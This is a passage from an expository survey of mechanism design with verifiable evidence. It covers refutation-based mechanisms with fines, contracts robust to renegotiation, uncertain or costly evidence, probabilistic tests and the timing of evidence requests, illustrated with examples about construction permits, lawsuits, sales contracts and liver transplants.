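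The firm would not need the draw if it could dismiss people or if every item were maximal evidence for some type. The 2025 version of Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz's paper adds that many settings naturally satisfy normality and one of these two conditions. In such settings, which include Dye's model of silence, neither control nor chance lets the designer implement anything more.

The two approaches also work well together. *Screening for breakthroughs* (2020) studies an agent who privately learns when a breakthrough occurs and can prove it then or later. The paper first uses Myerson's principle to consider only rules under which she reports the breakthrough at once and presents her evidence when told to. Normality holds because prompt evidence is the most informative, so by Bull and Watson's result the designer can ask for the evidence immediately.

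Researchers have also looked for conditions like normality in other models. In *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2025) study tests that each type passes with some probability. They find that the problem becomes much simpler if each type has one test that best screens out all the other types.

Myerson's 1982 principle also assumes that agents present evidence at a single stage. Deneckere and Severinov had studied gradual disclosure, but Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz leave its general analysis open.

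A recent application shows why normality still matters in practice. *Certifying Priority in Evidence-Based Allocation* (Huang and Lee, 2026) considers public housing authorities that favour applicants who are, for example, disabled or homeless. It assumes freely presented evidence, because an authority can tell applicants to submit everything but cannot check that they have. Its main result is that an authority can reserve homes for a group only if each member can submit something that nobody outside the group could submit. If the authority ranks applicants instead, this must hold for the group ranked at or above each cutoff.

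Suppose the authority wants to favour disabled applicants with a clean tenancy record. Such an applicant may have one paper that proves her disability and another that proves her clean record. If the authority cannot read the two together, neither is enough, since a disabled applicant with a bad record could submit the first and a non-disabled applicant with a clean record could submit the second. A combined file would restore normality and solve the problem. The authority could also ask for one of the two papers at random, but, as with the single interpreting job, this would deter false claims only if an applicant who failed to produce the paper lost more than her priority. This would require a further penalty such as a fine, which is hardly practical for people who need public housing.

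## 2024: sorting lies by who can refute them

A housing applicant may be the only person who knows what she left out of her file. But when several people know the facts, one may hold a document that refutes another's lie, and the designer can pay her to show it. Ben-Porath and Lipman's 2012 rules used this idea, but one required agents to move in turn and the other relied on a contest to name the highest number. In 2024, Banerjee and colleagues published a mechanism that needs neither. All agents act at the same time, and each names a state and shows evidence. The researchers sorted lies by who can refute them in order to design the payments.

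### A building firm and an environmental group

In their example, a government wants to approve a construction project if the threat to the environment is low, reduce it if the threat is medium and scrap it if the threat is high. A building firm and an environmental group both know the threat level. Whatever the level, the firm wants the largest possible project and the group wants none. The only evidence is of environmental damage, so it can prove that the threat is higher than someone claims, but never that it is lower.

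| | Low threat | Medium threat | High threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm can show | nothing | a report that rules out "low" | the report, and proof of a high threat |
| Group can show | nothing | nothing | proof of a high threat |

Suppose the threat is medium. The firm wants the government to believe it is low, and only the firm has the report that refutes this. The group wants the government to believe it is high, which nobody can refute. So each side is tempted to tell a lie that the other cannot refute.

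Banerjee and colleagues classify each lie by who has evidence against it. A lie is other-refutable if at least one agent other than the liar has such evidence, self-refutable if only the liar does, and nonrefutable if nobody does.

| True threat | False claim | If the firm makes it | If the group makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | low | self-refutable | other-refutable |
| Medium | high | nonrefutable | nonrefutable |
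| Low | medium or high | nonrefutable | nonrefutable |
| High | low or medium | other-refutable | other-refutable |

The classification treats two states as one if each agent has the same evidence in both. This does no harm when the outcome function satisfies measurability, because the designer then wants the same outcome in both states.

### Two facts about lies that nobody else refutes

Let s be the truth and s′ a false claim. If an agent cannot refute s′, all the evidence she has in s would also be available to her in s′. To support the claim, she must therefore show everything she has, and even that may not be enough.

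The second fact is that, for any nonrefutable lie, at least one agent cannot support it. If nobody can refute s′, then every agent's E(s) is contained in her E(s′). These sets cannot be equal for every agent, because s and s′ would then count as the same state. So at least one agent would have an item in s′ that she does not have in s. In the example, neither side can prove a high threat when the threat is medium, though both could if it were high.

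### Four payments

Each agent names a state and presents one item of evidence, which under normality can combine all the evidence she has. The government then follows the claim of agent 1, who can be either the firm or the group. The payments ensure that both sides tell the truth in every equilibrium, despite the great power agent 1 seems to have.

Suppose the difference between the best and worst decisions is worth less than $1 million to each side. The payments for two agents are then as follows.

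| When an agent has to pay | Amount |
|---|---|
| The other agent's evidence refutes her claim | $5 million, to the other agent |
| Someone has not shown all the evidence that would exist if her claim were true | $2 million |
| The two claims imply different evidence for her | $1 million |
| Someone has not supported one of the claims | up to $1 million, in proportion to the number of states her own evidence leaves open |

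If each agent refutes the other's claim, the two payments of $5 million cancel out. Both agents make the last payment, no matter which of them made the unsupported claim. With three possible states, an agent who shows nothing pays $1 million, and one who shows the firm's report pays two thirds of that, because the report leaves two states possible. Showing more evidence can therefore reduce this payment and never increases the others.

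The next table shows the cost, in millions of dollars, of each departure from honesty if the threat is medium and the other side is honest.

| | Refuted | Unsupported | Disagreement | States left open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group claims "low" | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Group claims "high" | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Firm claims "low" and shows its report | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Firm claims "low" and hides its report | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
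| Firm claims "high" and shows its report | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 3.67 |
| Firm claims "medium" and hides its report | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Either side would lose more from any of these than the decision is worth to it, so honesty is an equilibrium. But it may not be the only one, since each side might lie if it expects the other to lie.

### The order in which lies disappear

Banerjee and colleagues rule out other-refutable lies first. Suppose there is any chance that the group will claim the threat is low. The firm will then show the report, because doing so costs it nothing and earns it $5 million if the group makes this claim. The firm would receive the money even if it had claimed "low" itself. The group can avoid this payment by claiming "medium", which is true and so cannot be refuted. At worst, the switch costs the group less than $1 million through the decision, $2 million if "medium"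 lacks support, $1 million for disagreement and less than $1 million through the last payment. The total is less than $5 million, so the group prefers to tell the truth.

Now suppose the group tells a nonrefutable lie by claiming that the threat is high. Neither side can support this claim, so the group pays $2 million. The last payment now applies as well, which gives the firm a reason to show its report. Once it does, the claim "medium" has full support, and the group can save the $2 million by switching to it. The group gains by switching because it loses less than $1 million through the decision and at most $1 million for disagreement.

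Without the last payment, the firm might hide its report, and the group would then owe $2 million even for telling the truth.

The remaining lie is the firm's claim that the threat is low. The group now says "medium", a claim that the firm supports only if it shows its report. Hiding the report would trigger the last payment, so the firm shows it even while claiming that the threat is low. The two claims conflict about the firm's evidence, because "medium" implies that the firm has a report and "low" implies that it doesn't. The firm pays $1 million for this conflict, which is more than a larger project is worth to it, so it does better to say "medium" too. The group pays nothing, because both claims imply that the group has no evidence.

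A self-refutable lie can also misrepresent the other side's evidence. Suppose there were a fourth state in which the firm had no report but the group had a survey of rare birds. If the threat is medium and the firm claims this fourth state, only the firm's own report can refute the claim. But the group cannot produce the survey, so the claim lacks support and the firm pays $2 million. Banerjee and colleagues rule out such lies before they compare what the two claims imply about the firm. After that step, the group's claim must be right about the firm's evidence, so the firm, rather than the group, has to change its claim.

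### Why the firm can contradict itself

If the firm claims the threat is low but presents a report that refutes this, it isn't fined for contradicting itself. It pays only because its claim disagrees with the group's. A designer who needs just one good equilibrium could punish self-contradiction heavily. But Banerjee and colleagues need to rule out every bad equilibrium, and the firm could avoid such a fine by hiding the report.

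The designer can reward agents for showing more evidence because he can see how many states each item rules out. He can't reward the truth in the same way because he doesn't know it. When something is wrong with the agents' submissions, he therefore first gets them to present all their evidence, even if it contradicts their own claims, so that he can then use it to check the claims.

### What the theorem covers

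Banerjee and colleagues prove that a mechanism of this kind can fully implement an outcome function, whatever the agents' preferences, if and only if the function satisfies measurability. The result holds with as few as two agents and covers equilibria in which agents randomize their messages.

Even a small difference in evidence is enough. If only the group had evidence, and only when the threat was high, the government could still treat a high threat differently from the other two threat levels.

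The mechanism also works if agents instead rule out every choice that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, and then repeat this with the choices that are left. Showing all one's evidence is never worse than showing less, whatever the other agent does. These agents too end up telling the truth and showing everything.

Unlike Ben-Porath and Lipman's rule with turns, the mechanism needs normality, and unlike their rule for three or more agents, it needs large fines.

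### When agents cannot show everything

Without normality, measurability is not enough for a mechanism in which everyone acts at once. Kartik and Tercieux had already found a stricter necessary condition. For any state s, there may be other states where the desired outcome is different but nobody could refute a false claim of s. When s is true, someone must be able to rule out all of those states with a single document.

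The rental deposit dispute violates this condition. Suppose the tenant damaged both rooms. If he had damaged only the kitchen or only the bathroom, nobody could have refuted a false claim that he damaged both. The landlord would therefore need one photograph that rules out both possibilities, but a photograph of the kitchen doesn't rule out damage to the kitchen alone, and a photograph of the bathroom doesn't rule out damage to the bathroom alone.

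In the longer version of their paper, Banerjee and colleagues show that the condition is also sufficient when there are two or more agents and each can submit two documents. Each agent uses one document to refute other agents' claims and the second to support a claim about the state. The result doesn't apply if the adjudicator has time to look at only one photograph.

### When evidence costs money

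The argument against other-refutable lies assumed that the firm would show its report even for a tiny chance of earning $5 million. If showing the report costs $100,000, the firm will not show it when the chance of a lie is one in a thousand, because the expected reward is only $5,000. The group could then get away with lying occasionally.

Banerjee and colleagues solve this problem in two steps, using the same four payments at different sizes. A large enough reward for refutation makes other-refutable lies uncommon. Most claims an agent hears are then ones she cannot refute, and she needs all her evidence to support them. If the payment for leaving states open is large enough, she will show everything despite the cost. Once everyone shows everything, any other-refutable lie is certain to be refuted, so nobody tells any.

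The designer needs to know only an upper limit on the cost of showing evidence. If that limit is $1 million in the three-state example, the designer can satisfy the paper's conditions with payments of $11 million for a refuted claim, $2 million for an unsupported one, $1 million for disagreement and up to $7 million for leaving states open. No one makes these payments in equilibrium, but honest agents still bear the cost of showing their evidence.

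Kartik and Tercieux allowed only the cheapest evidence in equilibrium, which can prevent a designer from telling some states apart. Suppose the job applicant's former teacher also knows whether she holds a diploma, a licence, both or neither. The applicant can show either paper for free but must pay a fee to present both together. If she has both, her free options are to show nothing, the diploma or the licence. Whichever the employer asks for, an applicant with fewer papers can do the same, and neither she nor the teacher can challenge the false claim that she has both. An employer willing to let honest applicants pay the fee can tell all four types apart.

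Banerjee and colleagues offer another direct mechanism for designers who know what each item costs in each state. It needs only two agents and no integer game, but their proof for it covers only equilibria in which agents do not randomize.

### Three or more agents

With two agents, some of the fines have to go to an outsider, such as the government. With three or more, the agents can share all the fines among themselves, but an agent who received part of another agent's fine might withhold a document just to leave that agent's claim unsupported. Banerjee and colleagues therefore give the fine for an unsupported claim only to the other agents who supported it, or share it equally among everyone if none of them did. The payment for leaving states open goes to the agent whose claim lacks support, but she still has no reason to make such a claim because her own fine is much larger.

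The fines can also be very small if the designer can use lotteries. Banerjee and colleagues adapt an idea from Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima's 1994 work and divide the decision into many parts. The original mechanism determines the outcome with a small probability, and its fines shrink in proportion to that probability. Otherwise, the designer picks one of, say, 1,000 further rounds at random and follows the state that all agents, or all but one, named in that round.

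Each agent submits her original claim and evidence, a second claim, and one more claim for each of the 1,000 rounds. The original claims must be true for the same reasons as before. A fine for contradicting a neighbour's original claim makes the second claims true as well. The first agent to depart from these second claims in a later round pays another fine. If the whole decision is worth less than $1 million to each agent, each round is worth less than $1,000, so a fine slightly above $1,000 is enough. Nobody wants to be the first to lie, so nobody lies in any round.

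It is enough to fine an agent $1,003 for contradicting a neighbour, $1,002 for being the first to depart from the truth, and $1 for each round in which that agent is the only one to disagree. An agent would then pay at most $3,005 plus the reduced fines from the original mechanism. But everyone has to make more than a thousand separate claims about the same fact.

### Contracts that the parties can renegotiate

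A private contract between two parties has no other participant to receive the fines, and the two would rather keep the money than pay it to an outsider. Maskin and Moore (1999), in *Implementation and Renegotiation*, studied what agents can achieve when they can replace any outcome with one that both prefer. They assumed that the agents can predict the renegotiated outcome, that no further change would benefit both, and that neither ends up worse off than under the original outcome.

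Renegotiation can turn a punishment into a reward. In an example from Maskin and Moore, one of two agents must choose between a and b. In one state she should choose a, which she prefers to b. But both agents prefer a third outcome, c, to b, and she likes c best. If choosing b always leads them to renegotiate to c, she will choose b.

The problem can discourage investment. Suppose a seller can spend $25 to raise a product's value to the buyer from $60 to $100. Both can see whether she has invested, but a court cannot. If the contract sets a high price for the improved product, the buyer can refuse the product and bargain for a lower price. If they split the gains from trade equally, the price is $30 without the investment and $50 with it. The seller would then spend $25 to earn $20 more, so she doesn't invest. In Maskin and Moore's version of this example, no contract can solve the problem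 when the investment costs more than half the value it adds.

Evidence can solve it. Banerjee and colleagues prove that a two-party contract can survive renegotiation and implement the desired outcomes, whatever the parties want, if and only if one of the following holds for every two states with different desired outcomes:

- One of the parties can refute each state when the other state is true.
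- Both parties can refute one of the states when the other is true, and neither can do the reverse.

This is closely related to the condition that Bull and Watson found in 2004 for payments between two parties. Player 1 can receive more in state a than in state b only if she can refute b when a is true or player 2 can refute a when b is true. Swapping the players gives the condition for player 2 to receive more in a. A contract that must work whichever player should receive more in a needs both conditions. The cases covered by the 2024 theorem are the four ways to meet both: player 1 can refute in both directions, player 2 can refute in both directions, both players can refute b when a is true, or both can refute a when b is true.

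To prove that their condition is sufficient, Banerjee and colleagues use a contract with only two fines, both paid to the other party. An agent pays one fine if her own evidence doesn't support her claim and another, twice as large, if the other party's evidence refutes it. No money goes to outsiders, so the parties have no reason to renegotiate.

Suppose the buyer has a private test that can prove whether the seller invested, and the contract sets a price of $90 if she did and $50 if she didn't. If she has invested, the buyer could save $40 by claiming that she hasn't, but he would pay a $50 fine because he would have no failed test result to support his claim. If she hasn't invested but says she has, his test result refutes her claim and she pays him a $100 fine. She therefore earns $65 by investing, after subtracting the $25 cost, and $50 by not investing.

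If the test can prove only that the seller did invest, the contract no longer works, because the buyer would hide the result to pay less. The table compares different kinds of evidence, and its last column uses Bull and Watson's condition to show whether the contract can pay the seller more if she invests.

| Who can prove what | Meets the 2024 condition? | Can the seller get a higher price for investing? |
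|---|---|---|
| Buyer can prove either | yes | yes |
| Both can prove only that she invested | yes | yes |
| Buyer can prove only that she invested | no | no |
| Buyer can prove only that she did not invest | no | yes |
| Seller can prove only that she invested | no | yes |

In the last two rows, a simple contract works even though the evidence doesn't meet the 2024 condition. When the seller can prove that she invested, the contract can set a price of $90 if she shows her proof and $50 if she doesn't. The 2024 theorem is stricter because its contract has to work whatever the parties prefer, even if the seller wants a lower price. This requirement is useful when a designer knows nothing about preferences, but it is too demanding for most sales contracts.

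### What the designer and the agents need to know

The main mechanism does not require the designer to know what the agents want, but he needs an upper limit on how much the decision matters to them. Suppose the government assumes a limit of $1 million when approval is worth $3 million more to the firm than a smaller project. If the government follows the firm's claim, the firm can say that the threat is low, show its report, pay a $1 million fine for the disagreement and still gain $2 million. A cautious government can assume a higher limit, but every fine then rises in proportion.

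The fines are large. With ten agents, an agent whose claim is refuted by all the others would owe each of them 21 times the most that the decision could be worth to her, or 189 times in total. The full amount may not deter a firm that would go bankrupt before paying it. The version with small fines avoids this problem, but it needs at least three agents and a designer who can leave the decision to a lottery. Ben-Porath and Lipman's debtor example shows that with only two agents, no mechanism with small fines works in every case.

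Nobody pays fines in equilibrium, but a mistake could be expensive even for an honest agent. If the threat is medium and the group wrongly says it is high, the honest firm owes about $1.67 million, of which $1 million is for the disagreement and the rest for the states that its report leaves open.

The firm and the group must also both know the threat, and everyone must know what evidence each side has in every state. Suppose the threat is medium but the firm's researchers happened not to find the damage that the report was supposed to document. Both sides truthfully say "medium", but the firm cannot support the claim. Each side then owes $2 million for an unsupported claim and $1 million for leaving all three states open, although neither has lied or hidden anything. Banerjee and Chen (2022), in *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence*, study agents who know the state but cannot be sure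 what evidence the others have.

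## Evidence that may or may not exist: results up to 2026

The 2024 mechanism treats a missing report as a sign that something is wrong, which makes sense only if an honest building firm would always have one. If an honest agent may lack the document, a decision-maker who punishes its absence will sometimes punish honest agents for bad luck.

Refutation also becomes less reliable when the evidence may not exist. Suppose a lie is worth $1 million to the firm, and the environmental group has a one in ten chance of holding a document that refutes it. If the firm is fined only when the document turns up, the fine must be at least $10 million to deter the lie, because the firm pays only a tenth of it on average. If the chance is one in a thousand, the fine must be at least $1 billion.

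Dye showed in 1985 how a seller can conceal unfavorable evidence when others are unsure whether it exists. Later economists asked how much a designer can limit this concealment by announcing a rule in advance.

### Copying the evidence of a false state

Banerjee and Chen assume that all the agents know the state, but each knows only her own documents and how likely the others are to have theirs. The example in the latest version of their paper is a lawsuit over damage that may be low, medium or high. Both litigants know which it is. The plaintiff always wants a larger award and the defendant a smaller one, while the court wants the award to match the damage. Only the plaintiff might have useful evidence, a strong document that rules out low damage.

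| True damage | Chance that the plaintiff has the strong document |
|---|---|
| Low | 0% |
| Medium | 60% |
| High | 40% |

(The document might be rarer when damage is high because, for instance, a severe flood also destroys records.)

An agent's evidence refutes a claimed state if the agent could not have it in that state, even as part of a larger set of documents. A lie is refutable if someone has any chance of holding evidence that refutes it. The strong document refutes "low" but not "medium" or "high", because it can exist in both of those states. When evidence is certain and two states have different evidence, at least one of them can be refuted when the other is true. Here, medium and high damage differ only in how likely each document is, so neither claim is refutable when the other is true.

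Suppose the damage is medium and the plaintiff claims that it is high. She has the strong document with probability 0.6, but an honest plaintiff with high damage would show it with probability 0.4. She can match that probability by showing the document at random two times in three when she has it, since 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. Banerjee and Chen call this a perfect deception, in which agents withhold evidence at random to copy the evidence distribution of a false state.

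No rule can stop the litigants from passing off medium damage as high. Suppose a rule has an equilibrium that yields the right award for high damage, and both litigants behave the same way when the damage is medium, with the plaintiff withholding the document one time in three. Each then faces the same messages from the other as when the damage is high. Neither has a new move, because the plaintiff could have held the same documents if the damage were high. Neither can therefore gain by deviating, so the court makes the high award. The argument assumes that the litigants want the same things in both states, as most litigants do.

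A plaintiff with high damage, however, cannot imitate one with medium damage. She has the strong document only 40 per cent of the time and would have to show it 60 per cent of the time, and she can withhold a document but not create one. The court still cannot separate the two states, because an undetectable lie in one direction is enough to make them inseparable.

| True damage | False claim | Can the plaintiff's evidence refute it? | Can she copy the evidence for it? |
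|---|---|---|---|
| Low | medium | no | no |
| Low | high | no | no |
| Medium | low | yes, 60% of the time | yes |
| Medium | high | no | yes |
| High | low | yes, 40% of the time | yes |
| High | medium | no | no |

Between them, the two tests refute every false claim except a claim of high damage when the damage is medium. The court can therefore set a different award for low damage, but it must give the same award for medium and high damage.

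A rare document can change this. Suppose that a plaintiff with high damage has a 1 per cent chance of also holding an expert report that could not exist if the damage were lower. A plaintiff with medium damage still has nothing that refutes "high", but she can no longer copy the evidence for it, because she never has the report. The court can then make three different awards. In theory, a one-in-a-million chance would also be enough.

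Banerjee and Chen's theorem generalizes the example. A designer can fully implement an outcome function, whatever the agents' preferences, if and only if the function gives states s and s′ the same outcome whenever, in state s, no agent can refute the claim that the state is s′ and every agent can copy the evidence distribution of s′. When evidence is certain, this condition reduces to measurability. The theorem holds for two or more agents if each can show all her documents and the designer knows an upper limit on how much they value the outcome. It also assumes that, given the state, each agent's evidence is independent of the others'.

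### Scores, forecasts and bets

The mechanism behind the theorem never fines an agent merely for lacking a document. It relies instead on the other agents, who know the state and so know how likely she was to have one.

Each agent forecasts a neighbour's evidence by naming a state, and a scoring rule pays her according to what the neighbour then shows. If the named state gives probability q(E) to a set of documents E, and the neighbour shows E, the score is

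2q(E) − Σ q(E′)²,

where the sum runs over all the sets she might have shown. Suppose the damage is medium, the plaintiff shows everything she has and scores are in dollars. If the defendant names "medium", he receives 68 cents when the strong document appears and 28 cents when it does not, or 52 cents on average. If he names "low", he loses a dollar when it appears and gains a dollar when it does not, an average loss of 20 cents. With this rule, an honest forecast always has the highest average score.

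The plaintiff also names a state to describe her own evidence, and she pays a fine if that state implies different probabilities from the defendant's forecast. The court reduces the defendant's score by the amount the plaintiff's claim would have earned. The defendant cannot affect this amount, so his incentives stay the same, and he receives nothing if her claim matches his forecast.

All this works only if the plaintiff shows all her evidence. The other two devices give her a reason to do so when both litigants tell the same lie, for example by saying "low" when the damage is medium. The court pays a small reward for each document shown if the evidence refutes the shared claim, so the plaintiff shows the strong document whenever she has it. The defendant must forecast how likely she is to refute the claim and loses money if he is wrong, so he says 60 per cent. Any forecast above zero triggers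 a smaller reward for showing documents that refute nothing. The plaintiff therefore shows all her evidence in every case, the scoring rule leads the defendant to name "medium", and the plaintiff must also name "medium" or pay the fine.

These forecasts remove the need for enormous fines. If a lie is refutable only 10 per cent of the time, the forecast is 10 per cent, and a tiny reward is enough to make an agent show documents that cost her nothing to show. Once she shows them, a false claim leads to a fine for disagreement every time instead of one time in ten. Banerjee and Chen prove that no payment needs to be more than slightly above the most the outcome could be worth to anyone. For the firm, that limit is just over $1 million instead of $10 million.

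The mechanism uses bets to deal with lies that no document can refute. Banerjee and Chen compare this to a deck of cards with one black card missing. Someone who knows the card is missing, even if she hasn't seen the rest of the deck, can show it by accepting a bet that pays her 99 cents if a randomly drawn card is red and costs her a dollar if it is black. She would lose half a cent on average with a full deck, but gains about one and a half cents with the card missing.

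In the lawsuit with the rare report, suppose both litigants say "high" although the damage is medium. The court can offer the defendant a bet that pays him one cent if the plaintiff does not show the report and costs him $1.50 if she does. If the damage were high, he would lose half a cent on average. Because it is medium, he is certain to win whichever documents the plaintiff shows. Accepting the bet also triggers the reward for showing evidence, and the scores and the fine for disagreement then lead both litigants to state the true damage. In equilibrium, nobody bets or pays anything.

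The mechanism is meant to find the limit, and it does this without a contest over the highest number. Banerjee and Chen do not present it as a practical procedure.

They also consider agents who each know only part of the state. A more general version of their condition is still necessary and sufficient if the other agents' combined information always reveals what any one agent knows about the state. If it does so only with a probability that approaches one as the number of agents grows, the condition is still sufficient, and average payments shrink towards zero. Neither result covers the two-party dispute in which the debtor is only 99 per cent sure that her payment arrived.

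### Agents who have to look for evidence

Banerjee and Chen's agents receive their documents by chance before the mechanism begins, but people often have to search for them. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2026), in *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence*, studied two models of a single agent who knows her type but not what her search will turn up. In the evidence-acquisition model, the agent chooses how to search, privately sees which documents she has found and decides which to show. For example, a division of a company that wants money for a new product might run market research and pass on only some of the results. In the signal-choice model, she chooses a source, and she and the decision-maker learn the result together, as when a lawyer calls a witness or a job applicant names a referee.

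When the agent searches privately, the best mechanism may need seven stages:

1. The agent reports her type.
2. The decision-maker recommends a way of searching.
3. The agent searches and finds some documents.
4. She reports which documents she has found.
5. The decision-maker asks for one of them.
6. She shows a document.
7. The decision-maker chooses the outcome.

Normality makes stages 4 and 5 unnecessary, because the decision-maker can always ask for maximal evidence without first knowing what she has found. The first model then reduces to the second, because choosing how to search and what to show amounts to choosing the probabilities of what the decision-maker will see.

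Normality is stricter here than when evidence is certain, because maximal evidence has to prove everything about the documents an agent holds, which can be more than her type. Suppose a hospital employs nurses and drivers. Every nurse has a nursing certificate, half the nurses also have a driving licence, and drivers have only the licence. Each employee has to show exactly one document, so drivers have to show the licence. Nurses prefer the day shift and drivers prefer the night shift, but the hospital wants all the drivers and half the nurses to work days. It can do this by putting everyone who shows a driving licence on days and everyone else on nights.

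A nursing certificate proves that its holder is a nurse, but the hospital cannot get the same result by asking nurses who have both a certificate and a driving licence to show the certificate. The hospital must still give days to anyone who shows a licence, because otherwise drivers could claim to be nurses and get nights. Nurses with a licence can therefore always get days, so the other nurses must work nights, and the two groups differ only in whether they have a licence.

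Ben-Porath and colleagues also show when the decision-maker can predict which source to ask for. For a given type, one source is more informative than another if the decision-maker can reproduce the other's results by adding random noise to the first's, without giving any type a result she could not have produced before. If every type has a most informative source, the agent can report her type and use that source, so the decision-maker does not have to recommend one.

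### Does a random search make commitment useful?

In Hart, Kremer and Perry's example, the dean did not need commitment, but the professor already knew what evidence she had. Silva (2020), in *The Importance of Commitment Power in Games with Imperfect Evidence*, showed that earlier results that commitment is unnecessary do not hold in general when evidence is imperfect. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Acquisition of/Stochastic Evidence*, a draft of the article above, identified a class of problems in which they do hold.

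In the draft's running example, a worker can demonstrate her ability in various ways, all of which are accurate on average. Suppose her productivity is equally likely to be 50 or 100. If it is 50, she can choose a safe demonstration that always shows 50, or a gamble that shows 100 half the time and 0 otherwise. She can also show less than she has achieved.

Suppose first that the wage is fixed at 60 and the employer decides only whether to hire. If he hires everyone who shows 100, all the strong workers and half of the weak ones get the job. Their average productivity is about 83, so he wants to hire them even if he hasn't promised to. Only weak workers show 0, so he does not want to hire anyone who does. He could not do better by committing to a rule in advance.

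Now the employer sets the wage and wants to pay each worker exactly what she produces. If he can commit, he promises 100 to a worker who claims 100 and shows it, 50 to one who claims 50 and shows it, and nothing to anyone else. A weak worker who gambles then expects 50 on average, the same as if she were honest, so every worker can be honest and get the right wage. If he cannot commit, he pays a worker 50 after a failed gamble, because he then knows she is worth 50. She loses nothing by gambling, so he cannot deter it.

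Commitment can help the decision-maker when the agent is indifferent between outcomes but the decision-maker is not. For example, a weak worker may not care whether she gets 50 for certain or an even chance of 100 or nothing, but an employer who wants to pay the right wage does. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that commitment is unnecessary if, for each type, the decision-maker's payoff is a positive or negative multiple of the agent's payoff plus a constant. Under this condition, whenever every type is indifferent, the decision-maker is too. The condition always holds when there are only two possible decisions, such as whether to hire someone or fund a project.

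The result covers one agent. According to the draft, commitment can help with two agents, even in a problem as simple as deciding which of them gets an object. The same economists had found that the favoured-agent rule for such problems needs no commitment when evidence is certain.

### Tests that a liar may pass

In Ball and Kattwinkel's model, the agent reports her type, the decision-maker picks a pass–fail test, and the agent privately decides whether to try. Her type determines her chance of passing if she tries. Anyone can fail on purpose, so rewarding failure would also attract agents who could have passed.

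A shop that offers a student discount might have two checks for student status. Students pass check A 90 per cent of the time and other customers 30 per cent. For check B, the figures are 60 and 40 per cent. If the shop cancels a third of the passes on A at random, students pass 60 per cent of the time, as they would with B, but others pass only 20 per cent of the time. Ball and Kattwinkel call A more discerning for students, and prove that the shop can implement anything by giving students check A that it can implement by giving them check B.

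If every type has a most discerning test, the designer can use that test whatever outcomes he wants. He then needs only a table of the probabilities α(b | a) that type a passes the test for type b. The interpreter who speaks French and German has no most discerning test if there is time to test only one language, because the French test screens out one impostor and the German test screens out the other.

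Such a table cannot contain just any numbers. If honest agents always pass, it describes most discerning tests exactly when

α(c | a) ≥ α(b | a) · α(c | b)

for all types a, b and c. For example, if a passes for b half the time and b passes for c half the time, a must be able to pass for c at least a quarter of the time. When all the probabilities are zero or one, this is Green and Laffont's nested range condition.

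Imperfect tests let a seller charge different prices to different groups. Suppose some buyers value a product at $100 and others at $60, and a $100 buyer who claims to be a $60 buyer passes the test with probability α. If he fails, he leaves without the product and pays nothing. The seller charges the $60 buyers $60. A $100 buyer who lies expects to gain 40α dollars, so the seller can charge him up to 100 − 40α dollars without tempting him to lie. If α is 1/4, the price is $90. The price rises from $60 to $100 as the test goes from useless to perfect. Ball and Kattwinkel solve the general problem with many valuations and find the same gradual change between the two extremes.

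They allow buyers to walk away because an unlimited fine would make even a poor check almost as good as a perfect one. If the check catches only one liar in ten, a buyer who values the product at $100 expects to gain $36 by lying, and a fine of $360 deters him. Honest buyers pay no fines if they always pass the check. But if it wrongly failed 5 per cent of them, each would expect to pay $18 in fines on a product worth $60 to them.

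### When to ask for evidence

Patients waiting for a liver transplant in the United States have a priority score that rises as they become sicker. The authorities require new test results every week for the sickest patients and every one, three or twelve months for the others. Transplant centres may send results earlier. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez (2026), in *When to Request Evidence?*, cite records showing that centres promptly report results that raise a patient's priority and tend to wait until the deadline to report those that lower it.

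Their model has two periods and one patient, who always wants the liver. Her priority is high or low in each period and usually the same in both. Neither she nor the authority can see it without a test, which is costly to both. Without taking a test, she may still learn the result by chance, for example during an emergency. She can hide a result but not forge one. The authority announces in advance when it will request a test and how it will decide after the second period. It cannot pay or fine her.

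An authority that ignored her incentives would never request a test in the first period, when the information may soon be out of date. If tests are neither very cheap nor very expensive, it would request one in the second period only if it had received no result, good or bad, in the first.

The patient can exploit this by testing early and reporting the result only if it shows high priority. The authority then requests no further test and gives her the liver unless it learns that her priority has fallen, and she would not report a fall. Suppose she starts with a 70 per cent chance of high priority, her priority stays the same with probability 0.9, and she learns a result by chance 20 per cent of the time. Testing early raises her chance of a liver from about 67 to 71 per cent. This is worthwhile for her if the burden of a test is, say, 12 per cent of the liver's value to her.

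In such cases, Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez find that the authority should request a second test after a favourable result or no result, but not after an unfavourable one. It should give the patient the liver only if she reports high priority in the second period. She then has no reason to seek an early favourable result, because it no longer exempts her from a later test.

The request also makes silence informative again. Without a request, the authority cannot tell a patient who has no result from one who is hiding a bad result. After a request, anyone can get a result by taking the test, so the authority can refuse the liver to a patient who reports nothing.

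If testing is expensive enough for the authority and early testing is not worthwhile for the patient, the authority does better to request a second test only when it has received no result. It then promises the liver to anyone who reported high priority in the first period, even if a later result is unfavourable. This sends some livers to the wrong patients, but it gives nobody a reason to hide the later result.

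Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez suggest that transplant authorities could retest patients sooner when their priority has just risen. The records fit their explanation, but a model with two periods and perfectly accurate tests cannot show how much sooner the retest should be.

### Who knows what

The four models differ most in what the agent knows when she makes her claim.

| | What the agent knows at the start | Who decides what evidence to look for | What the decision-maker cannot see |
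|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and Chen | the state and her own documents | nobody, documents arrive by chance | the state and any hidden documents |
| Ben-Porath and colleagues | her type, but not what she will find | the agent, on the decision-maker's advice | her type and, if she searches privately, what she found |
| Ball and Kattwinkel | her type, but not whether she will pass | the decision-maker | her type and whether she tried |
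| Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez | only the probabilities | the agent, sometimes at the decision-maker's request | whether she tested and any hidden result |

In Banerjee and Chen's model, the court can ask a second informed person to forecast the evidence or bet on it. The decision-makers in the other models face only one agent, so they have to rely on the choice of test, the timing of requests and what the agent loses by failing.

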